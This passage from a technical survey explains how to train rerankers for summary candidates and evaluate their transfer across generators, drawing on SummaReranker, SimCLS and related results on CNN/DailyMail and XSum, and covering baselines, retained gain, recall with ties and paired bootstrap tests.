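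The gap may not always be serious. Liu and Liu trained SimCLS on candidates from publicly available, already fine-tuned models and describe no step to avoid the gap. SimCLS still improved BART by 2.28 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. SummaReranker, whose training avoided the gap, gained 1.99 points in nearly the same setting, from 44.48 to 46.47. The two rerankers differ in architecture and loss, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of avoiding the gap. But the SimCLS result shows that a reranker can learn something useful from summaries of documents the summarizer was trained on, at least on CNN/DailyMail.

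### The half-split procedure

Ravaut and colleagues avoid the gap by making sure that no generator summarises a document it has trained on. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Shuffle the training set and split it into two equal halves, $T_1$ and $T_2$.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on $T_1$ and another on $T_2$. Call the resulting generators $G_1$ and $G_2$.
3. Let $G_1$ write candidate summaries for the documents in $T_2$, and let $G_2$ write them for the documents in $T_1$.
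4. Score every candidate against the reference for its document, and label the candidates within each pool.
5. Train a single reranker on the union of the two sets of pools,

$$\{(D, \mathcal{C}_{G_2}(D)) : D \in T_1\} \;\cup\; \{(D, \mathcal{C}_{G_1}(D)) : D \in T_2\}.$$

The second step must start from a model that has not been fine-tuned on the dataset. A public checkpoint for CNN/DailyMail has already been trained on both halves, and further training on one of them would not undo that. The reranker still learns from every training article. Each pool comes from only one of the two copies, so learning to tell $G_1$ from $G_2$ would not help the reranker.

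The main drawback of this split is that it requires a second fine-tuning run, or a third if the finished system is to use a generator trained on the full training set. Ravaut, Joty and Chen used the same split to train SummaFusion, which reads the document and all the candidates and writes a new summary, and they list the extra fine-tuning among its limitations.

The procedure also leaves a mismatch in the other direction, because a copy trained on half the data writes somewhat worse summaries than a generator trained on all of it. Splitting the data into more parts would reduce the difference. With ten parts, each copy would train on 90% of the documents and summarise the remaining 10%, but this would take ten fine-tuning runs.

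Liu and colleagues had tried a remedy that needs no extra generators. They first trained Refactor on artificial candidates, which cover a wide range of ROUGE scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the two-step training gave 45.15 ROUGE-1 with BART's candidates, and 45.05 without the first step. On XSum, they used summaries from BART in the first step and from PEGASUS in the second, and the second step lowered ROUGE-1 on PEGASUS's test candidates from 47.45 to 47.32. Differences this small make it hard to tell whether the remedy narrows the gap much.

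A related mismatch appears when the generator keeps training after it has written the candidates. *COLO* (2022) describes this for a single model that both writes and ranks summaries. The simple approach, sampling candidates from the model and then training it further to rank them, also changes the summaries it writes, and according to *COLO* the updated model can rank only candidates from its old distribution. In *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2022), the generator and a separate reranker take turns training, and the reranker always learns from fresh samples. On CNN/DailyMail, reranking raised the final generator's ROUGE-1 from 46.86 to 47.63. Taking turns keeps the reranker up to date with the generator, but the samples are still summaries of documents the generator is training on, so the gap between seen and unseen documents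 remains.

### SummaReranker's base and transfer setups

After the half-split, the test candidates can come from two kinds of generator. In the base setup of Ravaut and colleagues, $G_1$ or $G_2$ produces them, so the reranker scores candidates from a generator whose outputs it has trained on. In their transfer setup, a public checkpoint of the same model, trained on the full training set, produces them. The reranker is trained the same way in both setups.

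The results below are for CNN/DailyMail, with 15 candidates from beam search and 15 from diverse beam search. The default is the generator's top-ranked candidate from whichever decoding method gives the higher ROUGE-1. The last column averages the relative gains in ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

| Test generator | Trained on | Default ROUGE-1 | Reranked ROUGE-1 | Gain in points | Mean relative gain |
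|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | First half | 42.50 | 46.12 | 3.62 | 9.36% |
| PEGASUS | Second half | 42.75 | 46.19 | 3.44 | 8.70% |
| PEGASUS | All data | 44.56 | 47.16 | 2.60 | 5.44% |
| BART | First half | 42.79 | 45.76 | 2.97 | 7.99% |
| BART | Second half | 42.93 | 45.96 | 3.03 | 7.98% |
| BART | All data | 44.48 | 46.62 | 2.14 | 5.05% |

In the base setup, reranking more than makes up for the lost training data. PEGASUS trained on half the data scores at least 46.12 with a reranker, compared with 44.56 for PEGASUS trained on all the data without one. The final summaries are even better in the transfer setup, but the reranker's mean gain falls from about 9% to 5.44% for PEGASUS and from about 8% to 5.05% for BART.

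The change of generator here is about as small as it could be. The half-data and full-data generators have the same architecture, pretraining and kind of training documents, and their summaries should have much the same style. The full-data generator was trained on twice as many examples, although the public checkpoints may also differ in details of the fine-tuning. Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge a possible mismatch, since the reranker has to judge summaries that may be better than any it learned from.

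Part of the fall is probably unrelated to this mismatch. The full-data generators' default summaries score roughly 1.5 to 2 ROUGE-1 points higher, which makes them harder to improve on. With 15 diverse-beam candidates, the BART copy trained on the first half had a default score of 40.70, and reranking added 4.35 points. The copy trained on the second half started from 41.93, and reranking added 3.68. The reranker had learned from both copies, so unfamiliar candidates can't explain the smaller gain on the second. The full-data BART started from 44.48 and gained 1.99.

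Ravaut and colleagues' calculation also exaggerates how much the gain falls for PEGASUS. They describe the 5.44% as an improvement on the diverse-beam default, but they could get that figure only by comparing each ROUGE score with the higher of the plain and diverse beam search scores. For the full-data PEGASUS, plain beam search has the higher ROUGE-2, 21.48 against 20.90. If every score is compared with the diverse-beam default, the gain is 6.4% in the transfer setup and still about 9% in the base setup.

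Measuring how much of the fall is due to the mismatch would require an own-generator reranker, trained on the full-data generator's summaries of documents that generator was not trained on. But the generator was trained on the whole training set, so apart from the test set, only the 13,368 validation articles are left, less than a twentieth of the number SummaReranker was trained on. The published results therefore show that the reranker still helps after a small change in the generator, but not how much worse the change makes it.

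Ravaut and colleagues also ran both setups on Reddit TIFU, a collection of about 42,000 forum posts with short summaries. For PEGASUS, the gain fell from 16.37% and 13.53% with the two copies each trained on half the posts to 9.34% with the full-data generator. For BART, the gain was −2.63% with one copy, 4.70% with the other and 1.69% with the full-data generator. The two BART copies differ only in which half they were trained on, so a difference of several percentage points may be due to chance on a dataset of this size.

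### Losses on XSum and the effect of mixing decoding methods

On XSum, reranking sometimes made the summaries worse, even in the base setup. When Ravaut and colleagues used only beam search for both the training and the test candidates, ROUGE-1 fell from 46.02 to 45.01 for one half-trained PEGASUS and from 46.26 to 45.25 for the other. The mean changes over the three ROUGE scores were −3.63% and −3.77%. The reranker had been trained on candidates from the same generator and decoding method, and the half-split had removed the gap between seen and unseen documents. A reranker can thus fail without any shift between training and test candidates, which is another reason to compare every transfer result with that of an own-generator reranker.

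XSum does not seem to lack better candidates. The best of 15 beam-search candidates from the full-data PEGASUS averaged 56.07 ROUGE-1 on XSum, nearly nine points above the model's first choice, compared with a gap of about seven points on CNN/DailyMail. But PEGASUS's first choice is harder to beat on XSum. With 15 diverse-beam candidates, it was the best in the pool 14.6% of the time, compared with 8.1% for a random choice. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 8.6% and 6.8%. SummaReranker found the best candidate at similar rates on the two datasets, 16.6% on XSum and 15.0% on CNN/DailyMail, so its advantage over PEGASUS's first choice was much smaller on XSum.

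Training on a mixture of beam search and diverse beam search helped. On CNN/DailyMail, in the transfer setup, it changed the reranked ROUGE-1 as follows:

| Test generator | Test candidates | Reranker trained on that method only | Reranker trained on both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | Beam search | 45.56 | 46.13 |
| PEGASUS | Diverse beam search | 46.86 | 46.83 |
| BART | Beam search | 44.60 | 45.08 |
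| BART | Diverse beam search | 46.47 | 46.50 |

Training on the mixture improved the reranker's choices among beam-search candidates by about half a point but made almost no difference for diverse beam-search candidates. Beam-search candidates alone are probably too alike to teach the reranker much. On XSum, a set of 15 beam-search candidates from PEGASUS had only 8.9 distinct ROUGE-1 scores on average, compared with 12.1 for diverse beam search. Combining the two methods widens the range of candidates, which should help for the same reason as in the length example.

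More variety did not always help. Ravaut and colleagues also trained and tested a reranker on all four decoding methods, including top-k and top-p sampling, and reached 47.04 ROUGE-1 with PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, slightly below the 47.16 with two methods. The larger pool contains better summaries, but the reranker did not select them.

On XSum, Ravaut and colleagues write that the failure with beam search "vanishes" when the reranker trains on the mixture. This is true for PEGASUS's beam-search candidates, but some of their other results in the transfer setup are still below zero:

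| Test generator | Test candidates | ROUGE-1, default and reranked | ROUGE-2, default and reranked | Mean relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | Beam search | 47.33, 48.12 | 24.75, 24.95 | 1.31% |
| PEGASUS | Diverse beam search | 46.78, 47.04 | 23.77, 23.27 | −0.65% |
| PEGASUS | Both | 47.33, 47.72 | 24.75, 24.16 | −0.53% |
| BART | Beam search | 45.24, 45.79 | 22.28, 22.17 | 0.33% |
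| BART | Diverse beam search | 44.15, 44.39 | 20.84, 20.35 | −0.81% |
| BART | Both | 45.24, 45.32 | 22.28, 21.46 | −1.68% |

ROUGE-1 rose in all six cases and ROUGE-2 fell in five, so whether the reranker failed depends partly on the metric. Ravaut, Joty and Chen later found the same pattern on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations. With diverse-beam candidates from PEGASUS, SummaReranker raised ROUGE-1 from 51.35 to 52.05 and lowered ROUGE-2 from 26.89 to 26.17.

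With the same 30 candidates, the XSum gains were higher in the base setup, at 0.37% and 0.60% for the two PEGASUS copies and 2.87% and 3.57% for the two BART copies. For BART, though, the full-data generator's default summaries were about 2.5 ROUGE-1 points better than the half-trained copies', so the drop to −1.68% has the same two possible causes as on CNN/DailyMail.

### Prompted language models

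Many current systems produce summaries by prompting a general language model, without fine-tuning it on a summarisation dataset. The half-split can't be used with these systems, because the researcher doesn't train the generator and so can't withhold half of the documents from it. To build the training data for *LLM-Blender*, Jiang and colleagues ran 11 open models on all 110,000 of their instructions, and split the instructions at random into 100,000 for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

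This is reasonable if the models have seen none of the reference answers, or have seen them equally often in each part. A random division makes the second condition likely. But if a model has seen the references in both parts, the reranker will do well in the test, and the mismatch with its training candidates will return when it scores answers to new instructions. At least one of the 11 models, Dolly V2, had seen some of the references, because it had been fine-tuned on Dolly-15K, a collection of human-written answers that supplied 7,584 of the instructions.

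It is usually impossible to check whether a commercial model was trained on a dataset's reference summaries. Jiang and colleagues note that little is disclosed about the training data of closed models such as GPT-4. CNN/DailyMail has been public since 2015, so its references, perhaps including those of the test set, may be in the web text used to train a large model. Training on the articles alone matters less, since the article is in the prompt anyway. When two generators are compared, one may have been trained on the references and the other not. The reranker could then fail on the second generator for this reason alone, even if the two would write very similar summaries of new articles.

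The safest substitute for the half-split is to take documents and references published after both generators' training data ends and divide them at random between training and testing. If there are too few to train a reranker, they can at least serve as the test set. Liu and colleagues' comparison is also worth repeating, by having each generator summarise older and newer documents of the same kind and checking whether its ROUGE scores are noticeably higher on the older ones.

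## Setting up the swap between generators and measuring the result

Once each generator has summarised only documents whose references it has not seen, researchers train a separate reranker on each generator's candidates and have every reranker choose from every generator's pools. The hard part is keeping the pools comparable and deciding what to compare each score with.

### Choosing the generators

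Two summarisers can differ in family (their design and pretraining) and in summary quality. If they differ in both, either could explain why a reranker fails to transfer. A good first pair therefore comes from different families but matches in summary quality.

BART and PEGASUS are closely matched on CNN/DailyMail. With diverse beam search, Ravaut and colleagues found that the two models' default summaries score within 0.1 ROUGE-1 points of each other. The candidate pools also seem to offer similar room for improvement, since the oracle score Ravaut and colleagues report for PEGASUS is almost the same as the one Liu and Liu report for BART. On XSum the two models are a poor match, because PEGASUS's default summaries score 2.6 points higher. So researchers have to check the match on each dataset, comparing both the average candidate and the best one.

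The next pair should differ in quality and, if possible, belong to one family. Singh and colleagues grouped their generators in roughly this way in a study of fine-tuned judges. They sampled 20 answers to each question from each generator and measured the share that was correct. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak generators scored 17 to 26% and the strong ones 42 to 50%. Both groups contain Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, so family is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. But the strong models are mostly newer, so this design can't separate the effect of strength from that of age.

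Singh and colleagues also never trained a judge on answers from its own base model, because earlier studies had found that models judge their own answers poorly and tend to favour them. A reranker built on RoBERTa avoids this problem, since RoBERTa doesn't generate summaries. A reranker built on one of the generators would need the same precaution.

### What has to stay fixed

All generators should summarise the same documents, and the documents should stay the same after any filtering. Researchers often drop documents whose candidate summaries all have the same score, because a reranker can't learn from them. Singh and colleagues, for example, needed one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator to form a training pair. Only 36% of the mathematics questions met this condition for the weakest generator, compared with 65% for the generator that met it most often. Weak generators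 lost hard questions because all their answers were wrong, and strong generators lost easy ones because all their answers were right. To prevent the judges from learning from different questions as well as different answers, Singh and colleagues kept only the questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong data.

Pool size has to be the same because a scorer can gain more from a larger pool. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that when language models judged open-ended answers, choosing the best of 4 raised the score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. Liu and Liu's test pools held 16 candidates per article on CNN/DailyMail but only 4 on XSum, because the larger setting lowered ROUGE-2 on XSum. The smaller pools must account for part of the smaller oracle gap on XSum, and perhaps for part of the reranker's smaller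 gain.

Pools of equal size can differ in how many distinct choices they offer. With 15 diverse-beam candidates per XSum article and the same decoding settings for both models, Ravaut and colleagues counted an average of 12.05 different ROUGE-1 scores in PEGASUS's pools and 7.37 in BART's. Adjusting BART's settings until its pools are equally varied would replace this difference with a difference in decoding. It seems best to keep the settings fixed in the main experiment, report the number of distinct scores, and repeat the test with adjusted settings if the numbers are far apart.

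The labels need the same metric, references and rule for picking positive and negative examples. The rerankers need the same architecture, number of training documents and number of training steps. Researchers should choose the final checkpoint using only validation pools from the training generator. Choosing it on the test generator's pools relies on labels that nobody would have when applying an old reranker to a new summariser.

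### The train-by-test table

With three generators, the results fill a table like this one, in which $f_A$ is the reranker trained on A's candidates and $f_{BC}$ is trained on candidates from both B and C:

| Training generator | A's test pools | B's test pools | C's test pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $f_A$ (own) | $f_A$ | $f_A$ |
| B | $f_B$ | $f_B$ (own) | $f_B$ |
| C | $f_C$ | $f_C$ | $f_C$ (own) |
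| All except the tested one | $f_{BC}$ | $f_{AC}$ | $f_{AB}$ |

Cells in the same column can be compared directly because their rerankers all choose from identical pools, so only training can explain a difference between them. Cells in the same row share a reranker but use different pools, which may differ in how much any reranker could gain.

The last row shows whether variety in the training candidates helps with an unfamiliar generator. For a fair comparison, the total amount of training data should not grow, so if each single-generator reranker learns from 90,000 pools, $f_{BC}$ should learn from 45,000 of B's and 45,000 of C's, covering the same documents. Each pool should still come from one generator, since otherwise the reranker could reduce its training loss by learning which generator is better.

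Results for mixed pools, in which A and B both contribute candidates for the same document, need a separate table. A reranker can do well on these pools by recognising which candidates came from the better summariser, as in the stacking experiments of Liu, Dou and Liu. Mixed pools therefore need an extra baseline that always takes a candidate from the generator with the higher average score on validation documents. Reporting how often the reranker chooses from each generator also helps, because a reranker that takes 95% of its choices from A may have learned little about the summaries themselves.

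Each reranker should be trained several times with different random seeds, which change the initial weights of its new layers and the order of the training examples. If the candidates are sampled, the candidate pools also depend on a seed. Three runs per reranker are a reasonable minimum, though they give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary.

### What to compare each score with

A single score such as 39.5 ROUGE-1 says almost nothing about transfer. Every column of the table needs several other scores from the same pools:

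| Comparison | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| A random pick from the pool | The score is high only because the candidates are good |
| The generator's own top choice | The reranker beats chance but makes the system worse |
| A length-only rule | The reranker has learned only to prefer a certain length |
| The same scorer before training | The pretrained model already provided the gain |
| The own-generator reranker | No reranker of this design could do much better on these pools |
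| The oracle | The pools contain nothing better to choose |

The expected score of a random pick is the average score of all the candidates, so no sampling is needed. This average can be close to the score of the generator's top candidate, as it was for BART on CNN/DailyMail.

The length-only rule should be chosen on the training generator's outputs, just as the reranker is trained on them. Researchers can try "longest", "shortest" and "closest to $n$ words" for several values of $n$ on A's validation pools, then apply the best rule to B's pools. If the rule does as well as the transferred reranker, there is no evidence that anything besides a length preference transferred. If the reranker does better, it has learned something else, though tests that isolate a single cue would be needed to identify it.

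An untrained scorer can also help detect whether one test set is harder than another. Singh and colleagues asked Ministral-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to compare pairs of answers before any fine-tuning. It judged 33.8% of the weak generators' pairs correctly and 29.1% of the strong generators' pairs. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the better answer in both presentation orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. Because the model had not been fine-tuned on any generator's answers, a similar drop after training on weak answers would not by itself be evidence of a transfer problem.

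### Gain, share of the oracle gap and retained gain

Let $\hat{c}_f(D)$ be the candidate that reranker $f$ chooses for document $D$, and let $\mu$ be the quality metric. Over $N$ test documents, the reranker's score is

$$M(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{D} \mu\bigl(\hat{c}_f(D)\bigr).$$

Write $M_0$ for the score of a baseline, either the random pick or the generator's own choice, and $M^{*}$ for the oracle score. Three common measures are then

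$$\text{absolute gain} = M(f) - M_0, \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{M(f) - M_0}{M_0},$$

$$\text{share of the oracle gap} = \frac{M(f) - M_0}{M^{*} - M_0}.$$

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls the last of these "recovery" and measures it from a random pick. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) uses the same ratio for reranking a classifier's shortlist, but measures it from the classifier's first choice. The baseline can make a large difference. On XSum, SimCLS closed 15.5% of the gap between a random candidate and the oracle, but only 9.5% of the gap between PEGASUS's default summary and the oracle. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 25.9% and 22.9%.

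Researchers should compute the ratio from averages over all documents. Averaging per-document ratios would give enormous weight to documents whose candidates are nearly equal, and the ratio is undefined when they are exactly equal.

None of these measures compares the transferred reranker with the own-generator reranker. For B's pools, the natural way to do so is

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{M(f_A) - M_0}{M(f_B) - M_0},$$

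which is 100% if the reranker trained on A does as well as the one trained on B, and 0% if it does no better than the baseline.

### An invented example

Suppose that two generators and two rerankers produce these ROUGE-1 scores:

| Choice of candidate | A's pools | B's pools |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| A-trained reranker | 43.0 | 39.5 |
| B-trained reranker | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| Oracle | 50.0 | 44.0 |

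With the random pick as the baseline, the measures are:

| Reranker and pools | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Share of the oracle gap | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-trained on A | 3.0 | 7.5% | 30% | 100% |
| A-trained on B | 1.5 | 3.9% | 25% | 62.5% |
| B-trained on B | 2.4 | 6.3% | 40% | 100% |
| B-trained on A | 2.0 | 5.0% | 20% | 66.7% |

On B's pools, the A-trained reranker gains 1.5 points and the B-trained reranker gains 2.4, so the A-trained reranker loses 37.5% of the gain that training on B's outputs provides. Comparing the A-trained reranker's relative gains, 7.5% on A's pools and 3.9% on B's, overstates this loss at about half, because B's pools leave less room for any reranker to improve. The oracle is only 6 points above a random pick on B's pools, compared with 10 points on A's.

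The share of the oracle gap closed is misleading in the other direction. It understates the loss from the swap because B's candidates are apparently easier to rank than A's. The share falls only from 30% to 25%, a drop of one sixth, but the B-trained reranker closes 40% of the gap on B's pools.

Retained gain, however, depends on the baseline. If B's own top choice scored 38.5, the A-trained reranker would keep 1.0 of the 1.9 points gained over it, or 53%. Retained gain is also unstable when the own-generator reranker gains very little, and meaningless when that reranker does worse than the baseline. This happened on XSum when SummaReranker learned only from beam-search candidates and chose among beam-search candidates from the half-trained PEGASUS models. In such cases, the difference between the two rerankers in points, 0.9 in the example, is a better measure to report.

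The absolute scores are still needed to decide which system to use. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) makes this point about recommendation systems, where a fixed candidate set is a fair way to compare rerankers but can't show how well the full system will work. In the invented example, even the transferred reranker scores higher on A's pools (42.0) than the own-generator reranker does on B's (40.4). Someone who cares only about the final ROUGE score would choose generator A with either reranker.

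### Measuring the ranking itself

The measures so far depend only on the candidate that comes first. Pairwise accuracy uses the whole ranking. For one document, let $P$ be the set of candidate pairs $(i, j)$ in which $i$ has the higher metric score, and let $s_i$ be the reranker's score for candidate $i$. Then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr),$$

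averaged over documents that have at least one such pair. The half point treats a tie as a guess. This is important for language models that give scores on a fixed scale. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of comparisons were ties. It was right in 67.6% of the comparisons in which neither its scores nor the reference labels tied. Counting unresolved ties as half correct reduced this to 55.2%. Rerankers like SummaReranker output continuous scores and should rarely have this problem.

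Pairwise accuracy weights all pairs equally, including pairs of poor candidates that a system would never return. It can also overestimate how well a scorer picks the best candidate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language-model judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate at picking a verified reference from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one. This drop is partly unavoidable, because the best candidate has to beat every alternative.

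Recall at $k$ asks how often a best candidate is among the reranker's top $k$. With $m$ candidates and a single best one, a random ranking has a recall of $k/m$. ROUGE often gives several candidates the same top score, and then a random ranking does better. If $b$ candidates share the highest score, its recall is

$$R@k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-k}{b}}{\binom{m}{b}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that all $b$ of the best candidates fall outside the top $k$. For $m = 15$ and $k = 5$, one best candidate gives 33.3%, but three tied ones give $1 - 120/455$, or 73.6%. The correction also matters for averages over real pools. Ravaut and colleagues computed recall at 5 for 15 diverse-beam candidates from PEGASUS:

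| Dataset | $k/m$ | Random ranking, with ties | PEGASUS's own order | SummaReranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 33.3% | 33.6% | 35.9% | 50.8% |
| XSum | 33.3% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 56.7% |
| Reddit TIFU | 33.3% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 53.3% |

On Reddit TIFU, SummaReranker looks 20 points better than chance when ties are ignored, but less than seven points better when they are counted. Generators differ in how many ties their pools contain, so a table that ignores ties could show a false improvement or decline between generators.

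Recall counts all misses equally, whether the chosen summary is 0.1 or 20 ROUGE points below the best one. Researchers should therefore report recall together with the gain.

The correlation between the reranker's scores and the metric over all candidates for all documents is a measure to avoid, because some documents are easier to summarise than others. A scorer can achieve a high correlation by recognising the easy ones, which doesn't help it choose between summaries of the same document. Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, and its choices achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. The candidates came from two sizes of Llama model,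 so the exact figures may not carry over to a single summariser.

Finally, an average gain can hide how often a reranker makes the result worse. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) counted both improvements and harmful changes when selectors chose among five candidate programs, with the first candidate as the baseline. Over 2,888 trials, a language-model selector replaced an incorrect program with a correct one 199 times and did the reverse 98 times, for a net gain of 3.50 percentage points. A selector that ran automatically generated tests made 80 improvements and only 2 harmful changes, for a net gain of 2.70 points. The two gains were not statistically distinguishable, despite the large difference in harmful changes. For summaries, the equivalent measure is the share of documents on which the reranker's choice scores below the generator's own choice. A transferred reranker that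 lowers the score on many more documents than the own-generator reranker is a riskier replacement than its average suggests.

### Testing whether a difference is real

In the invented example, the B-trained reranker beats the A-trained one by 0.9 points on B's pools. To find out whether this could be due to the choice of test documents, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which works as follows:

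1. For every test document, subtract the A-trained reranker's score from the B-trained reranker's score.
2. Draw $N$ documents at random from the $N$ test documents, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the documents drawn.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and sort the averages.

The middle 95% of the averages is a confidence interval for the difference. If it excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due only to which documents were in the test set. Goyal, Li and Durrett used this kind of test for the human preferences described below.

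The pairing is important because documents vary much more than rerankers do. An article that is hard to summarise gives both rerankers a low score, and when both choose the same summary, the difference is exactly zero. If the two sets of scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{N}}.$$

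Suppose there are 1,000 documents, both standard deviations are 12 points, and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. The standard error is then 0.17, and the 95% interval around the difference of 0.9 points runs from about 0.6 to 1.2. A test that ignored the pairing would set $\rho$ to zero, which would raise the standard error to 0.54 and widen the interval to about −0.2 to 2.0. The same result would then look inconclusive.

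The bootstrap has to resample whole documents, even for pairwise accuracy. A pool of 16 candidates contains 120 pairs, but the pairs share candidates and a reference, so they are far from independent. Landesberg resampled prompts with all their answers for this reason. For retained gain, each draw should recompute the numerator and denominator from the same documents. The interval will be very wide if the own-generator reranker's gain is small, which is a useful sign that the ratio is unreliable.

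Hu's main experiment used three seeds, and the bootstrap resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's observations together. This avoids treating three runs on one task as three separate tasks, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary with new seeds, so researchers should also report every run. If three runs of the B-trained reranker score 39.6, 40.4 and 41.2, an average advantage of 0.9 points is not convincing, even if the interval over documents is narrow.

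A large table also makes it easier to find a significant difference by chance. Twelve transfer cells with four metrics give 48 comparisons, and about two or three would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no real differences existed. It therefore makes sense to name one main comparison and one main metric before running the experiment. Hu similarly wrote down in advance the expected size of the oracle gap and the expected order of the selectors.

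### Why a few generators support only narrow claims

Adding documents makes the estimate more precise only for the generators in the table. If $f_A$ loses 0.9 points on B's pools, with a narrow interval, we can conclude that rerankers trained on A lose about 0.9 points on B with these documents and settings. The experiment samples only two generators from a larger population, so it can't show whether rerankers generally lose points on a new one.

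Filling every cell provides less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Three generators give six transfer cells, but each generator is involved in four of them, so one unusual summariser can affect most of the results. If researchers test on four generators and find a loss on all of them, the pattern could still be due to chance. Were gains and losses equally likely, all four results would point in the same direction 12.5% of the time. It takes six generators to bring this below 5%. This calculation also assumes that the generators are independent, and two summarisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model hardly are.

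*References Matter* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit in a study of summarisation metrics. Two of its three datasets had outputs from only four systems, all of them language models, and it warns that this restricts conclusions about system rankings. A transfer study with a few generators can still give useful evidence if it reports results for each pair of generators separately. The row for rerankers trained on all other generators can also serve as a small test of generality, because each cell shows how a reranker performs on a generator it has never seen.

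### When ROUGE is a poor label for a new generator

Every result in the table depends on the metric $\mu$, which labels the training candidates and scores the final choices. If $\mu$ is ROUGE, the table measures how well a reranker finds the candidates most similar to the references. This may be a reasonable measure of quality for BART and PEGASUS, which were trained to imitate those references. A prompted language model may write in a different style that readers prefer, but that style will lower its ROUGE scores.

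Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three summarisers. BRIO is a model fine-tuned separately on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. T0 is a prompted model whose training included both datasets. GPT-3 was prompted too, and as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, its training had not included either dataset as a summarisation task. Three raters per article saw all three summaries and chose the best one or ones. The articles were 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published in 2022, after the datasets. ROUGE was computed on older articles, 500 from each standard test set:

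| Summariser | Rated best, CNN | ROUGE-1, CNN | Rated best, BBC | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 38.49 | 20% | 49.66 |
| T0 | 8% | 35.06 | 30% | 44.20 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 31.86 | 57% | 28.78 |

Raters clearly preferred GPT-3 on both datasets, but ROUGE ranked it last on both. On XSum, GPT-3 scored more than 20 ROUGE points below BRIO. BERTScore, a newer metric, also ranked GPT-3 below BRIO, and none of the reference-free metrics that Goyal and colleagues tried matched the human ranking on both datasets.

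This is partly because the references are often poor. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge the reference summaries along with those from 18 model settings. On XSum, the raters considered only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 57% of PEGASUS's summaries and 97% of those from the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, prompted without examples. XSum uses each BBC article's opening sentence as the reference and removes it from the text, so the reference can easily contain facts that the remaining article doesn't. Across systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings of relevance was 0.72 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.30 on XSum. For faithfulness on XSum, it was −0.27.

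These comparisons are between systems, whereas a reranker compares summaries from one system. A penalty that applies equally to all of GPT-3's summaries would not change which of them is best. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found some support for this view. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L wrongly scored fine-tuned models above prompted ones, but it agreed better with the raters within each group. Among the prompted models, a difference of more than 5 ROUGE-L points usually meant a better human rating. But differences between rerankers are normally much smaller, and the labels have to be right for individual summaries, not just for averages over many articles.

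*References Matter* collected human ratings of four language models' summaries in 12 genres and found that, for individual summaries, the ratings had weak or no correlation with any of the reference-based metrics it tested. Adding more references did not help. Scores also depended heavily on who wrote the reference. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with 11 human summaries each, the paper scored every human summary against the other ten. The ROUGE-1 scores for a single article spanned about 35 points on average, while those for the outputs of all the summarisation systems spanned less than 20.

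A mismatch in length could even make transfer appear to fail when it hasn't. In Goyal and colleagues' study, BRIO's BBC summaries averaged 20.2 words and GPT-3's averaged 27.7, while XSum's references average 23.2. The comparison is rough because the articles differ, but it resembles the length example, in which one generator writes too little and the other too much. ROUGE would tend to favour BRIO's longer candidates and GPT-3's shorter ones. A reranker trained on BRIO's candidates might then choose long GPT-3 summaries and score badly, although readers might like them just as well. A reranker trained on GPT-3's own candidates would look better mainly because it had learned to choose shorter summaries, closer to the length of the references.

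Current language models have not made human references obsolete. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated human references and summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five-point scales. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence. So similarity to a good reference may still be a useful label for content, even where it is a poor label for style.

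Better references are one remedy. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarise articles from both datasets. *SCURank* (2026), a method for ranking candidate summaries, uses their summaries as references for 54 CNN/DailyMail and 53 XSum articles. These are enough for a small test but far too few to train a reranker. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the datasets' references with summaries written by language models, which are easy to produce in large numbers. In a transfer experiment, such references could favour whichever generator writes most like the model that supplied them, so that model should not be related to any of the generators.

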